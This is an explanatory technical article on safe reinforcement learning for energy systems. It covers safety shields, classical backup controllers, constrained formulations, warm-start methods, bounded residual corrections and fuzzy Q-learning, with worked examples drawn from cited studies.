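# Safety shields and backup controllers for reinforcement learning agents in energy systems

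## What can go wrong when a learning agent runs an energy system?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its decisions by acting, observing the results and receiving a numerical reward. Researchers have applied it to batteries, heating plants, transmission networks and microgrids (small local power networks that can run with or without the main grid). It can cut costs without requiring an accurate model of the equipment in advance. But the agent learns by trial and error, and on real equipment some errors cause outages or damage. A safety shield is a component between the agent and the plant that passes, changes or replaces each action the agent proposes. When the shield refuses an action, a backup controller can take over, such as a thermostat, a fixed rule or another controller that engineers designed and already trust.

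### The agent and its plant

*Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) simulates a site with a grid connection and several ways to produce and store energy. A gas boiler supplies up to 2 MW of heat, and a combined heat and power unit burns gas to produce up to 1 MW of useful heat and 0.8 MW of electricity together. The battery holds 2 MWh and charges or discharges at up to 0.5 MW. The site also has a heat pump, a hot-water store, a wind turbine and solar panels.

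Every fifteen minutes the agent receives the *state*: heat and electricity demand, wind and solar output, the electricity price, the charge in each store, the hour and the weekday. It answers with an *action*, a power set-point for each machine it controls. A quarter of an hour later comes the *reward*, here a negative number that grows worse with the energy bill and with any mismatch between the heat produced and the heat demanded. The agent's *policy* is its rule for turning states into actions, and learning means changing the policy so as to raise not the next reward but the discounted sum of all later ones, the *return*:

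Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. Ceusters and colleagues gave their unshielded agent γ = 0.9, so a euro saved six hours (24 steps) from now counts for about eight cents. The agent discounts future harm in the same way, so at noon it gives little weight to the battery being empty at the evening peak.

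Two functions summarise what the agent expects. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy the Q-values satisfy a recursion, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

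where s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there. Many algorithms start with poor guesses for Q and move each guess towards the right-hand side as experience comes in.

That experience has to include actions the agent does not currently favour, or it would never find out whether any of them are better. Trying such actions is called *exploration*, and agents usually do it by adding randomness to their choices. In the simulated site, the unshielded agent's training noise had a standard deviation of 0.329 on a scale where each action runs from −1 to 1. For the battery, that is a random change of about 0.16 MW, a third of its full power, at every step.

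### The controllers already in the plant

Classical controllers already run a site before a learning agent is added. The simplest is the thermostat, which switches heating on below one temperature and off above another. A PID controller gives finer control by setting a valve or a burner from the present error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and the error's rate of change (derivative). *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) reports that PID remains the most widely adopted controller in industry, mainly at the lowest level of control. Supervisory controllers above that level choose the set-points that the lower loops track.

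A priority rule is an ordered list of which machine to use first. The rule at Ceusters and colleagues' site covers only heat. If demand is below 0.5 MW, the combined unit's minimum heat output, the boiler supplies all the heat. Between 0.5 and 1 MW, the combined unit follows demand and the boiler stays off. Above 1 MW, the combined unit runs at full output and the boiler supplies the rest. The rule is easy to check, but it doesn't account for electricity prices or the battery, so it misses possible savings. Model predictive control uses an optimiser to look for those savings. It plans the coming hours from a model and forecasts, carries out the first step, then plans again. It needs a decent model, which somebody has to build and maintain. In an earlier benchmark by the same group, learning agents worked without such a model and, once trained, could outperform a linear version of predictive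 control.

Electricity also needs control on much shorter timescales. Inverters, the electronic converters that connect batteries and solar panels to an alternating-current network, commonly use *droop control*. *Quantification and Regulation of Energy Reserves for Distributed Frequency and Voltage Control* (2026) gives the rule as

ω = ω* − m(P − P*)  and  V = V* − n(Q − Q*)

Here ω is frequency, V is voltage, P is active power and Q is reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing net work and is unrelated to the Q-value in reinforcement learning. Stars mark set-points, and m and n are fixed gains. When an inverter has to deliver more power, it lets its frequency drop slightly. Other units detect the drop and deliver more too, so they share the load without exchanging messages. The idea comes from the fly-ball governors of steam engines (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues,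 2026, *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems*). Under droop control the frequency settles away from its set-point, and a slower controller has to remove the error.

*Bio-inspired Microgrid Management based on Brain's Sensorimotor Gating* (Papageorgiou, Giannopoulos and Spantideas, 2025) divides microgrid control into three layers: primary control, such as droop, acts over milliseconds to seconds; secondary control restores frequency and voltage over seconds to minutes; and tertiary control schedules and trades over minutes to hours. The agent at the example site belongs to the top layer, and PID loops below it track its set-points. Its fifteen-minute interval also suits Europe's coupled day-ahead market, which has traded in fifteen-minute units since delivery day 1 October 2025 (SDAC, 2025). This arrangement protects the plant from some of the agent's mistakes, but the lower loops will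 track a bad set-point for fifteen minutes unless something overrules it.

### What a bad set-point can break

Voltage typically has to stay within 5% of its nominal value, which Akter and Nazaripouya (2026) use as their safety limit in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*. Lines and substations also have a power limit, their rated power. According to *Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the power limit prevents equipment from overheating, and the voltage limit keeps the supply stable for devices on the network.

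A battery's state of charge has a minimum and a maximum. If an agent tries to discharge an empty battery, it gets no power, and the grid connection has to cover the shortfall or, on an islanded site, customers go short. Temperature limits protect people and machines. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a suite of simulated power-system problems for learning agents, includes a data-centre task that counts overheating in the server zone as a safety cost, separate from the energy bill.

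The energy balance is the limit that matters most at the example site. If the agent misjudges electricity, the grid makes up the difference, up to the connection's capacity. Heat has no outside supplier, so rooms get cold if the agent produces too little.

### Why a penalty comes too late

Designers can build the limits into the reward, but the agent may still break them. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025), the battery agent's reward is its trading income minus the cost of battery wear and a penalty, weighted by a factor λ, whenever its command would push the charge past a limit. If λ is too low, the agent ignores the limit, and if it is too high, the agent becomes overcautious and stops exploring. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) add in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that even with a sensible weight, the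 policy can stay close to the limit and occasionally cross it, because it maximises only the combined reward.

Ceusters and colleagues trained an agent without a safety shield. Its reward included a penalty for heat mismatch, which counted 50 kW of missing or surplus heat the same as one euro of energy cost. The acceptable mismatch was 15% of demand. Before training, the agent's nearly random actions produced far too much heat, and the mismatch was 146%. After 525,150 steps, equivalent to fifteen years of operation, the mismatch averaged 21% over five runs, and the learning curve never reached the 15% limit. The trained agent produced too little heat, as one would expect when burning less gas lowers the energy cost in its reward.

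A larger weight on comfort might well have brought the final figure under 15%, so the experiment does not prove that penalties always fail in the end. Whatever the weight, though, the agent receives the penalty only after its action has left the rooms cold. It needs such experiences to learn, and the exploration noise keeps producing more of them. Training in a simulator helps a good deal by moving the early breaches off the real plant, but Su and colleagues warn that errors in the simulated dynamics can themselves lead to unsafe actions.

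### Soft, chance and hard constraints

Whether an agent is "safe" depends on which guarantee is claimed for it. Ceusters and colleagues rank three levels, from soft to chance to hard, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines them formally. The cost c(s, a) measures how badly a step breaks a limit.

- A **soft constraint** bounds an expected total: E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d. One bad evening is acceptable if enough quiet ones offset it.
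- A **chance constraint** bounds a probability: P(the plant enters an unsafe state at any step of the period) ≤ δ.
- A **hard constraint** holds at every step, with probability one: P( c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ ) = 1 for all t.

A small chance of a breach at each step can make a breach very likely over a year. A year has 35,040 quarter-hours. If each carries a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a breach, independently of the others, there will be three or four breaches a year on average and a 97% chance of at least one. Wachi and colleagues use the inequality that the probability of at least one breach is never more than the expected number of breaches. To be 99% sure of a year without a breach, it is therefore enough to keep the expected number below 0.01, or about three in ten million per step.

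Su and colleagues note that power systems have to satisfy most of their constraints at every instant, though some voltage and line limits allow brief violations. How strict a hard constraint is also depends on its threshold. The one at the example site allows a 15% heat mismatch, which Ceusters and colleagues themselves call relatively high.

The standard framework for the soft kind is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next given the action, a reward and a discount factor. The constrained version adds the cost c and the budget d. Write R(π) for the expected return of policy π and C(π) for its expected discounted cost. The task is to maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, and the usual method folds both into one expression, the Lagrangian:

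L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ[ C(π) − d ]

The agent adjusts π to raise L. Meanwhile the algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ, which acts as a price on breaches:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η[ measured cost − d ] )

with η a small step size. If costs run over budget the price goes up, and if they stay under it the price drifts back towards zero. Nobody has to guess the penalty weight any more.

Pan and colleagues trained an agent to schedule 54 generators on a simulated transmission network of 118 nodes. With operating cost as its only reward, the agent ran the system for £1.58 million a day and overloaded lines in 36% of evaluations. Adding multipliers to penalise overloads cut that rate to 6% but raised the cost to £3.50 million a day. The extra cost came largely from keeping the network within its limits, so the lower figure was not a realistic option. The safer agent's overload rate rose to 16% when the researchers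 cut line ratings to 85% of their original values, and to 9% when they raised demand by 15%.

Akter and Nazaripouya found a smaller gain from the multiplier on a much smaller test network. After training, a plain agent left 0.49% of voltage readings outside the band and an agent with a multiplier left 0.41%, though the largest single deviation was slightly worse with the multiplier. Occasional breaches also continued late into training. Their own variant added a module that simulated the power flow from each training action and corrected any action that would push voltage outside the band. The trained agent then had no violations in 50 test episodes of one simulated day each, even with the module switched off. This is a short test, but it suggests that an agent learns something from having its actions corrected beforehand that it doesn't learn from being penalized afterwards.

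The multiplier is still a penalty. It rises only after breaches have raised the measured cost, and it limits the expected cost without guaranteeing that the next quarter-hour will be safe. Enforcing a hard constraint during learning requires a mechanism that acts on each action before it reaches the plant.

### What the old controller is good for

The plant's existing classical controller can help keep a learning agent safe in three ways. It can be the agent's **starting point**, so that learning begins from the priority rule instead of random set-points. It can be a **reference** for the shield, which can check whether the classical controller could still keep the plant safe after a proposed action. It can also be the **backup** that acts when the shield rejects an action. SafeFallback, a method by Ceusters and colleagues, uses the priority rule as the backup. The Simplex architecture, an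 older design from control engineering, similarly pairs a complex controller with a simple trusted one.

*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2008 paper by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues at Siemens, gave an early and unusually clear statement of the idea in reinforcement learning. It calls a transition *fatal* if its reward falls below a threshold τ. A state is *supercritical* if no policy starting there can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition. A state is *critical* if some policy can guarantee this, but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. All other states are *safe*.

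Their test case was a simplified gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming damages the machine. At each step the agent can raise the fuel level f by 0.05, lower it by 0.05 or leave it alone, and the humming h follows

hₜ₊₁ = max( 2fₜ₊₁hₜ , fₜ₊₁/5 )

When f is above 0.5, the humming multiplies at every step. The reward, computed from the new values, is 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)², and the fatal threshold is −1.

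If an agent starts at fuel f = 0.5 and humming h = 0.1 and raises the fuel seven times, to 0.85, the humming reaches about 1. If the agent then cuts fuel at every step, the reward never falls below about −0.23. An eighth increase, to 0.90, gives an immediate reward of 3.1, more than twice the optimal policy's average of 1.17, but the agent can no longer save the turbine. Even if it cuts fuel as fast as possible, the humming passes 10 on the fourth step and the reward drops to about −2. An agent that considers only the immediate reward would see nothing wrong with the eighth increase, and an agent that explores at random will sooner or later make it.

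Hans and colleagues' answer had two parts. A *safety function* estimates, for each state and action, the lowest reward that will occur if the agent takes the action and the backup policy takes over from there. The *backup policy* leads the turbine back to familiar, safe states whenever the agent reaches an unknown one and cannot pick a safe action. For plants that already run without reinforcement learning, they proposed using the existing controller as the backup, provided it acts safely. In the simulation this was a single line: raise the fuel if f is 0.4 or less, otherwise lower it. Where no such controller exists, they suggested learning one from a changed Bellman equation that maximises the worst reward to come instead of the sum:

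Qₘᵢₙ(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ r , max over a′ of Qₘᵢₙ(s′, a′) ]

The agent then explored outwards in levels, trying every action the safety function allowed in known states before moving on to newer ones. It did so once with the fixed rule as backup and once with a backup learned from 324 recorded transitions. Neither run produced a fatal transition. The learned backup was less safe, so the safety function ruled actions out sooner than necessary and the agent explored a smaller area. One of the learning methods still recovered the optimal policy from the data of either run. The test problem was a deterministic toy with two state variables and three actions. The group left errors in the safety function, larger state spaces and a real turbine for later work.

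## How can a classical controller give the agent a safe start?

At the example site, the priority rule can match heat production to demand from the first day, so an agent that starts by behaving roughly like the rule would avoid most of the untrained agent's early errors. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report that developers of building agents usually train them in a simulator first because exploration in an occupied building is costly. But each site needs its own calibrated simulator, whereas the old controller is already running and usually has logs.

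### Copying the controller's behaviour

*Behaviour cloning* is ordinary supervised learning. The developer takes a log of M steps, each with a state sₜ and the action uₜ that the classical controller chose, and adjusts the parameters θ of the agent's policy π to minimise the squared difference between the two controllers' actions:

L(θ) = (1/M) Σ ‖ π_θ(sₜ) − uₜ ‖²

For on/off decisions, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the logged action. Neither loss includes a reward, so the clone copies the controller's behavior, including its wasteful actions.

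In *Reinforcement learning building control approach harnessing imitation learning*, Dey, Marzullo and colleagues gave a building agent a starting policy taken from accepted rules. This shortened training and reduced unstable behaviour during early exploration, and the agent later found a better strategy than the rules.

The clone's main weakness is its limited training data. *Towards Off-policy Evaluation as a Prerequisite for Real-world Reinforcement Learning* points out that building logs come from deterministic controllers and cover only a small part of the possible states and actions. For example, a thermostat that holds a room between 19 and 21 °C produces a log with hardly any data at 12 °C. If the boiler fails overnight and the room cools to 12 °C, the thermostat will still call for heat, because its rule covers every temperature. The clone has little or no data at that temperature,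 so its output depends on how the neural network extrapolates. The clone's own small errors can also take the room outside the logged temperatures. If it heats slightly too little, the room ends up a little colder than any in the log, where the clone is less accurate and its next error may be larger.

Cloning also initializes the policy but not the Q-values. If the Q-values start out random, the first learning updates push the policy in more or less random directions, and the agent can quickly lose what it copied. Cloning therefore does not guarantee safe behavior before or after learning resumes.

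### Filling the replay buffer

Many algorithms store past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer* and learn from random samples of it. A developer can fill the buffer with the classical controller's transitions before the agent has any of its own. *Advanced Building Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explored this as a way to give a building agent expert knowledge. The agent inherits evidence about what the old controller's actions are worth. It still has to train on that evidence before it acts, or its first actions will be as random as ever. (Fuzzy Q-learning can skip the data and write operating rules directly into the initial Q-values.)

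A seeded buffer can also hold the agent back. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (Li and Zhang, 2026) compared a warm start with a cold one in a simulated two-storey office in California. The agent set the supply air and supply water temperatures every five minutes over one mild July day. The cold start used an empty buffer, while the warm start used one holding 1,440 transitions, or five days' worth, from the building's fixed schedule, which heated the water to 77 °C in occupied hours.

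| Controller | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | $41.27 |
| Agent with seeded buffer | $37.18 |
| Agent with empty buffer | $35.57 |
| Lowest settings all day | $35.51 |

The agent seeded with the schedule's data ended up costing $1.61 a day more. Li and Zhang attribute this to the data biasing the early Q-values towards hot water. Their algorithm, soft actor-critic, also rewards randomness in the policy, which made it harder for the agent to settle on the lowest settings. Seven variations in the reward, the planning horizon and the agent's inputs did not help, and the seeded agent still cost at least $37.35 a day.

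The task was unusual because the best policy was to turn everything down as far as possible. Li and Zhang list three conditions that together produced the effect: a schedule about 16% more expensive than the optimum, a best action at the very edge of the allowed range, and comfort limits that never forced the agent to heat. They expect a smaller bias in winter. The experiment is weak evidence about safety, since neither trained agent violated the comfort limits. But it does show that a poor teacher can keep hurting an agent's performance long after training has settled.

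### Learning offline, then online

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains the agent entirely on logged data before it controls anything. Unlike cloning, it uses the rewards, so the agent can improve on the controller that produced the data. But the Q-values of actions missing from the log are guesses, and an agent that chooses the action with the highest Q-value tends to pick the ones it has overestimated most.

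One remedy is to penalise the agent for leaving the data. The algorithm TD3+BC chooses the policy that maximises the average, over logged states s and actions a, of

w·Q(s, π(s)) − ( π(s) − a )²  with  w = α / (average of |Q|)

The first term favours actions with high Q-values, and the second is the cloning loss again. Dividing by the average size of the Q-values keeps the two terms in balance whatever the scale of the rewards. With α = 2.5 and actions scaled from −1 to 1, moving 0.5 away from the logged action adds 0.25 to the cloning loss. The agent will therefore make that move only if it raises the estimated Q-value by more than 10% of that average size.

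The penalty keeps the agent close to the old controller's behaviour, which also limits how much the agent can improve. One option is to remove the penalty once the agent is running and collecting its own data, and let ordinary learning take over. Liu, Balaji and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Policy Regularization for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning in HVAC Control*, using heating and cooling in a simulated five-zone building of 464 m². They generated 250,000 steps of data with a rule-based controller, trained each agent offline for 50,000 steps and then let it learn online for 35,000 steps, about a year at fifteen minutes per step. They repeated this in three climates, with three random starts in each.

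The direct approach dropped the cloning penalty at the switch. The group's own method, WISMAQ, kept the penalty and added a term that encourages exploration when a moving average of the Q-values is high enough compared with its value 500 steps earlier. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. "Early" is the average score over the first five evaluations after the switch, which cover roughly four months, and "late" is the average over the last five.

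| Climate | Direct, early | Direct, late | WISMAQ, early | WISMAQ, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, dry | 45.1 | 26.9 | 77.1 | 99.7 |
| Mixed, humid | −4.4 | 5.3 | 69.2 | 100.2 |
| Cool, marine | 75.8 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 98.6 |

The group reports that direct fine-tuning made the offline policy worse, with performance collapsing as the agent met combinations of states and actions that were not in the log. The tables don't give the offline policy's own score, so the size of the initial drop is unclear. The late scores also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 70 points in the hot and mixed climates. At least one run in each climate must have finished below the random policy. Overall, direct fine-tuning used 8% less energy than WISMAQ but had 2.4 times the comfort penalty. It did even worse in a simulated data centre, scoring −78 while WISMAQ scored 100.

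WISMAQ differed from the direct approach in several ways, including its use of ten Q-networks, so its better results can't be attributed to the retained penalty alone. A rival method that also kept a cloning penalty, and adjusted its weight automatically, held or improved its score in all three climates. This is consistent with the idea that the agent needs something to keep it near the old behaviour while its Q-values adjust, but the cloning term is only a penalty and provides no guarantee.

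Liu, Balaji and colleagues also tried WISMAQ with no offline training and an empty buffer, and it failed to learn a better policy. This is weak evidence against cold starts in general, because the cloning term probably had little to copy except the agent's own untrained actions. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents can find good building-control policies with no pre-training. Together with the empty-buffer result from the California office, this suggests a warm start matters more for the first weeks than for final performance.

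### Correcting the controller within a bound

The methods so far replace the old controller with a policy that resembles it. Another option is to leave the controller running and let the agent add a limited correction:

u = clip( u₀ + δ·tanh(z), u_min, u_max )

u₀ is the classical controller's output, z is the output of the agent's neural network and δ is the largest correction allowed. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and clip limits the result to what the machine can do. Engineers have added learned corrections to fixed controllers since 1988, according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026). Later versions start the network's output at zero, so the combined system at first behaves exactly like the old controller.

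The combined heat and power unit at the example site follows heat demand between 500 and 1,000 kW, and δ is set to 100 kW. When demand is 800 kW, the priority rule sets the unit to 800 kW, and an untrained network with z = 0 leaves it there. If the agent later produces z = −1, the correction is −76 kW and the unit delivers 724 kW. When demand is 950 kW and z = 1, the rule's setting plus the correction is 1,026 kW, which clipping reduces to 1,000 kW.

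The site tolerates a heat mismatch of 15%. At a demand of 800 kW, the largest possible correction of 100 kW is 12.5%, so the agent cannot break the limit whatever it learns. At 600 kW, the same correction is 16.7%, so the agent can break it. Setting δ to 75 kW would keep the mismatch within 15% at every demand the unit follows. This guarantee depends on the rule matching demand exactly, because any error in the rule uses up part of the margin. The guarantee also doesn't apply to storage, where corrections add up. A 100 kW correction to the battery moves 25 kWh every quarter-hour, so four in a row shift the 2 MWh battery by 5% of its capacity. If the battery was nearly empty, that may be enough to break its limit.

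*Residual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to inverters that regulate voltage on simulated networks of 33, 69 and 118 nodes. The classical controller was an optimiser with a deliberately wrong model, which overstated the resistance and reactance of the lines by 50% (30% on the largest network). For the first ten days the agent only collected data, and the system performed about as well as the optimiser alone. Performance fluctuated slightly when learning began, then rose above the optimiser's. Over the last 50 of 300 days, the gap between the agent's performance and that of an optimiser with a perfect model was 44%, 50% and 75% smaller on the three networks than the gap for an agent that had learned from scratch.

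Here the warm start performed better at both the beginning and the end, the opposite of the result in the California office. This is probably because this optimiser was already close to the best action, whereas the office schedule was far from it.

The size of the bound also matters, because a small bound can keep the agent from reaching the best action, while a large one gives it more to search and makes its early learning fluctuate more. The best bound was about 60% of the original action range on the two smaller networks and about 30% on the largest. Since the best bound isn't known in advance, Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate one and then training a second, smaller correction on top of the first. They handled voltage limits through penalties in the reward, which don't guarantee that the voltage stays within those limits.

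A system can also check each learned correction before applying it. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) uses a battery and a supercapacitor to smooth the power demand of a simulated data centre. A fixed rule divides the work between the two devices, and a neural network, trained offline on a model of them, adds bounded corrections. Before applying a correction, the system predicts the power imbalance one step (a hundredth of a second) ahead, with and without it. If the correction would increase the imbalance by more than a set tolerance, the system applies the rule's command unchanged. The paper describes this check as conservative, but not a full guarantee that power, ramp rate and charge will stay within their limits. The system also relied on a perfect preview of the next 0.64 seconds of demand.

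### Building the policy around a predictive controller

Where a site already has model predictive control, the agent can take over part of its job. Arroyo, Manna and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced model predictive control (RL-MPC) for building energy management*, shortened the controller's planning from 24 hours to a single fifteen-minute step and used a learned value function for everything after that. At each step the controller chooses the action a that maximises

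−(predicted cost of the next step) + γV(s′)

subject to the model and the operating limits, where s′ is the state the model predicts. The controller inherits the model, the limits and a procedure for estimating the building's present state from measurements. Further learning changes only V, so the agent cannot forget the rest.

The group tested this on a detailed simulation of a Belgian house with underfloor heating and a 15 kW heat pump. The temperature had to stay between 21 and 24 °C while the family was at home. For comparison, they trained a plain learning agent that first learned to imitate the house's thermostat from a month of data and then trained for a million steps in a simplified model of the house. This agent could not keep the temperature within the limits in the detailed simulation. The simplified house had reacted more gently to the heat pump, so the agent had learned that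 staying within the limits was easy. The same algorithm kept the temperature within the limits when it trained directly in the detailed simulation.

RL-MPC used the failed agent's value function and the same simplified model, yet it met the comfort limits because it estimated the state afresh and checked the next step against the model every time. Without the value function, the controller looked only fifteen minutes ahead and missed the limits when the family's schedule changed them.

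Conventional predictive control did about as well as RL-MPC, so the experiment shows that learning did no harm here, but not that it helped. The experiment also used perfect forecasts, and the optimiser penalised discomfort heavily but could in principle still allow it. Arroyo and colleagues state that RL-MPC has no theoretical guarantee. Even a hard limit in the optimiser would protect the house only as far as the model predicts the house's behaviour correctly.

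It is also possible to learn the predictive controller's own parameters. Chen, Cai and Bergés (2020), in *Gnu-RL*, introduced this approach to buildings with a policy that is itself a small optimisation problem. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, developed it further. Their agent starts by imitating the existing controller, with the loss

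L(θ) = (1/M) Σ [ ‖xₜ₊₁ − x*ₜ₊₁‖² + w‖uₜ − u*ₜ‖² ]

where x is the logged indoor temperature, u is the logged heating power and the stars mark what the agent's own optimiser would have predicted and chosen. The parameters θ include physical quantities such as the house's heat capacity, as well as the weights on comfort and energy.

The two halves of this loss need different data. A log from a house with a constant set-point is easy to imitate but contains little information about how the house heats up and cools down. Varying the set-point would provide more, but the log would then no longer show the controller's normal behaviour. Mulayim and colleagues prioritised imitation and accepted a poorer model. When learning resumed, the model's physical structure kept the controller's behaviour reasonable, although some parameters drifted to impossible values, including one that implied sunshine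 cooled the house.

### Does a good start make a shield unnecessary?

An agent can still need a shield after learning to imitate the old controller and practising further. Mulayim and colleagues tested an agent with a cloned start and a million steps of practice in an occupied Belgian house, where it let the temperature drop and drew a complaint on the second day. A separate fixed rule blocked any set-point below 17 °C.

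In *Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls*, Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2025) also started their agent by imitation. The agent saved energy compared with a conventional proportional-integral controller, which used 45% more, but they acknowledge that the conventional controller kept the temperature within its limits better. The energy saving may justify the agent's looser temperature control in an office, but the agent would not satisfy a hard constraint. *Efficient and assured reinforcement learning-based building HVAC control with heterogeneous expert-guided training* combines expert rules, historical data and simple physical models to give the agent its start. This greatly reduced training time, but the method still adds a shield during operation to further reduce temperature violations.

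The bounded correction comes closest to working without a separate shield, because its limit applies at every step and so acts as a simple shield itself. With δ at 75 kW, the combined heat and power unit stays within tolerance however badly the agent learns. SafeFallback performs well before any training for a similar reason, because the priority rule still applies. A cloned policy or a seeded buffer does not limit the agent in this way once its parameters start to change.

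Testing the starting policy before it controls the plant would catch some failures. *Off-policy evaluation* uses the old controller's data to estimate how a new policy would perform. *Towards Off-policy Evaluation as a Prerequisite for Real-world Reinforcement Learning* does this with an approximate model of the building, and resamples the data repeatedly to show how uncertain the estimate is. A simulation study applied this method to ten policies trained by imitation. But these estimates are least reliable in states the old controller never visited, which is also where an imitation policy is most likely to fail.

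## How does fuzzy Q-learning build on operating rules?

Fuzzy Q-learning stores the old controller's behaviour in a table of written rules, whereas a cloned policy stores it in neural network weights that nobody can read. An operator can fill in the table before the agent takes its first action and later check which rules the agent has changed.

### Fuzzy sets and fuzzy control

Suppose the operator of a 200 kWh battery follows two rules: charge at 50 kW when the charge is low, and discharge at 50 kW when it is high. To apply these rules, a computer needs an exact cutoff between "low" and "high." If the cutoff is 50%, the battery switches from charging at 50 kW to discharging at 50 kW when the reading rises from 49.9% to 50.1%.

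Fuzzy sets avoid the jump. A reading can belong to "low" and "high" at once, each to a degree between 0 and 1, and a *membership function* gives the degree. Let "low" fall in a straight line from 1 at 20% charge to 0 at 80%, and let "high" rise from 0 to 1 over the same range. At 62% charge,

low = (80 − 62)/60 = 0.3  and  high = (62 − 20)/60 = 0.7

The degree to which a rule's IF part holds is its *firing strength*, α. If the IF part joins several conditions with AND, the designer multiplies their degrees or takes the smallest. Each rule also has a conclusion c, here a power in kilowatts, positive for charging. The controller's output is the average of the conclusions, weighted by firing strength:

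a = Σ αᵢcᵢ / Σ αᵢ

At 62% charge, this gives 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × (−50) = −20 kW, so the battery discharges slowly. At 50%, the two rules cancel out and the battery stays idle.

This is fuzzy control, which does not yet involve any learning. It needs no model of the plant, but it works only as well as its rules. In *Self-Learning Cloud Controllers*, Jamshidi, Sharifloo and colleagues (2015) list common problems with rules that people write in advance. The operator may know what to do in only some situations, may write rules that work but waste money, or may write good rules that go out of date. Their controller added and removed rented servers, but the same problems apply equally to rules for controlling a battery.

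Some evidence suggests how much expert rules can be improved. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) describes a microgrid study in which a search algorithm rewrote the fuzzy rules and removed the less useful ones. The best version cut costs by only 2% compared with the experts' rules, but cut peak load by 26%.

### The algorithm, step by step

Glorennec and Jouffe (1997), in *Fuzzy Q-learning*, used reinforcement learning to find the conclusions. They adapted Q-learning, the standard method based on the Bellman equation, so that the fuzzy rules produce both the action and its Q-value. They compared it with a genetic algorithm on a small control problem, centring a cart. (Hamid Berenji had already used the name "fuzzy Q-learning" in 1994.)

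Each rule keeps its IF part but now has a list of candidate conclusions, each with its own q-value. Jouffe (1998) explains in *Fuzzy inference system learning by reinforcement methods* that learning tunes only the conclusions. The fuzzy sets stay as the designer defined them. Głowaty (2005) restates the original method in *Enhancements of Fuzzy Q-Learning Algorithm*.

1. Measure the state s and compute the firing strength αᵢ(s) of every rule.
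2. For each rule, pick one conclusion cᵢ. With probability 1 − ε, take the candidate with the highest q-value. Otherwise take a random one.
3. Send the plant the weighted average a, and compute its Q-value in the same way: Q(s, a) = Σ αᵢ(s)qᵢ(cᵢ) / Σ αᵢ(s).
4. Observe the reward r and the next state s′. Compute the value of s′ on the assumption that every rule uses its best conclusion: V(s′) = Σ αᵢ(s′) · max over c of qᵢ(c) / Σ αᵢ(s′).
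5. Compute the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between what the step turned out to be worth and what the table predicted: Δ = r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a).
6. Correct each picked conclusion by its rule's share of the firing: qᵢ(cᵢ) ← qᵢ(cᵢ) + βΔ · αᵢ(s) / Σ αᵢ(s), where β is the learning rate.

When the battery is at 62% charge, the "low" rule fires with strength 0.3 and its best candidate is +50 kW, while the "high" rule fires with strength 0.7 and its best candidate is −50 kW. Both candidates have a q-value of 2. The output is −20 kW, and its Q-value is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.

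Over a quarter of an hour the battery delivers 5 kWh and its charge drops to 59.5%. The firing strengths shift a little, but the best q-value in both rules is still 2, so V(s′) = 2. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9,

Δ = 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = 0.8

With β = 0.5, the value of +50 kW in the "low" rule rises to 2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 2.12, and the value of −50 kW in the "high" rule rises to 2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 2.28.

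The battery discharged and the result was good, yet the update also raised the q-value of *charging* when the charge is low. The algorithm cannot tell which conclusion produced the reward, so it credits both in proportion to their firing strengths. A q-value therefore describes how well a conclusion works in combination with the conclusions the neighbouring rules were using at the time. *Fuzzy Inference Systems Optimization by Reinforcement Learning* (Boumehraz, Benmahammed and colleagues, 2001) uses a variant that corrects each rule by its own error, r + γV(s′) − qᵢ(cᵢ), but the target is still the same for every rule.

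Ordinary Q-learning converges to the right values if the agent tries every action in every state often enough and the learning rate shrinks suitably. The proof of this assumes a separate entry for every state, but in fuzzy Q-learning neighbouring states share entries. Buşoniu, Ernst and colleagues showed convergence for a version that has a model of the plant in *Consistency of fuzzy model-based reinforcement learning* (2008), and described most of the model-free fuzzy methods as heuristic.

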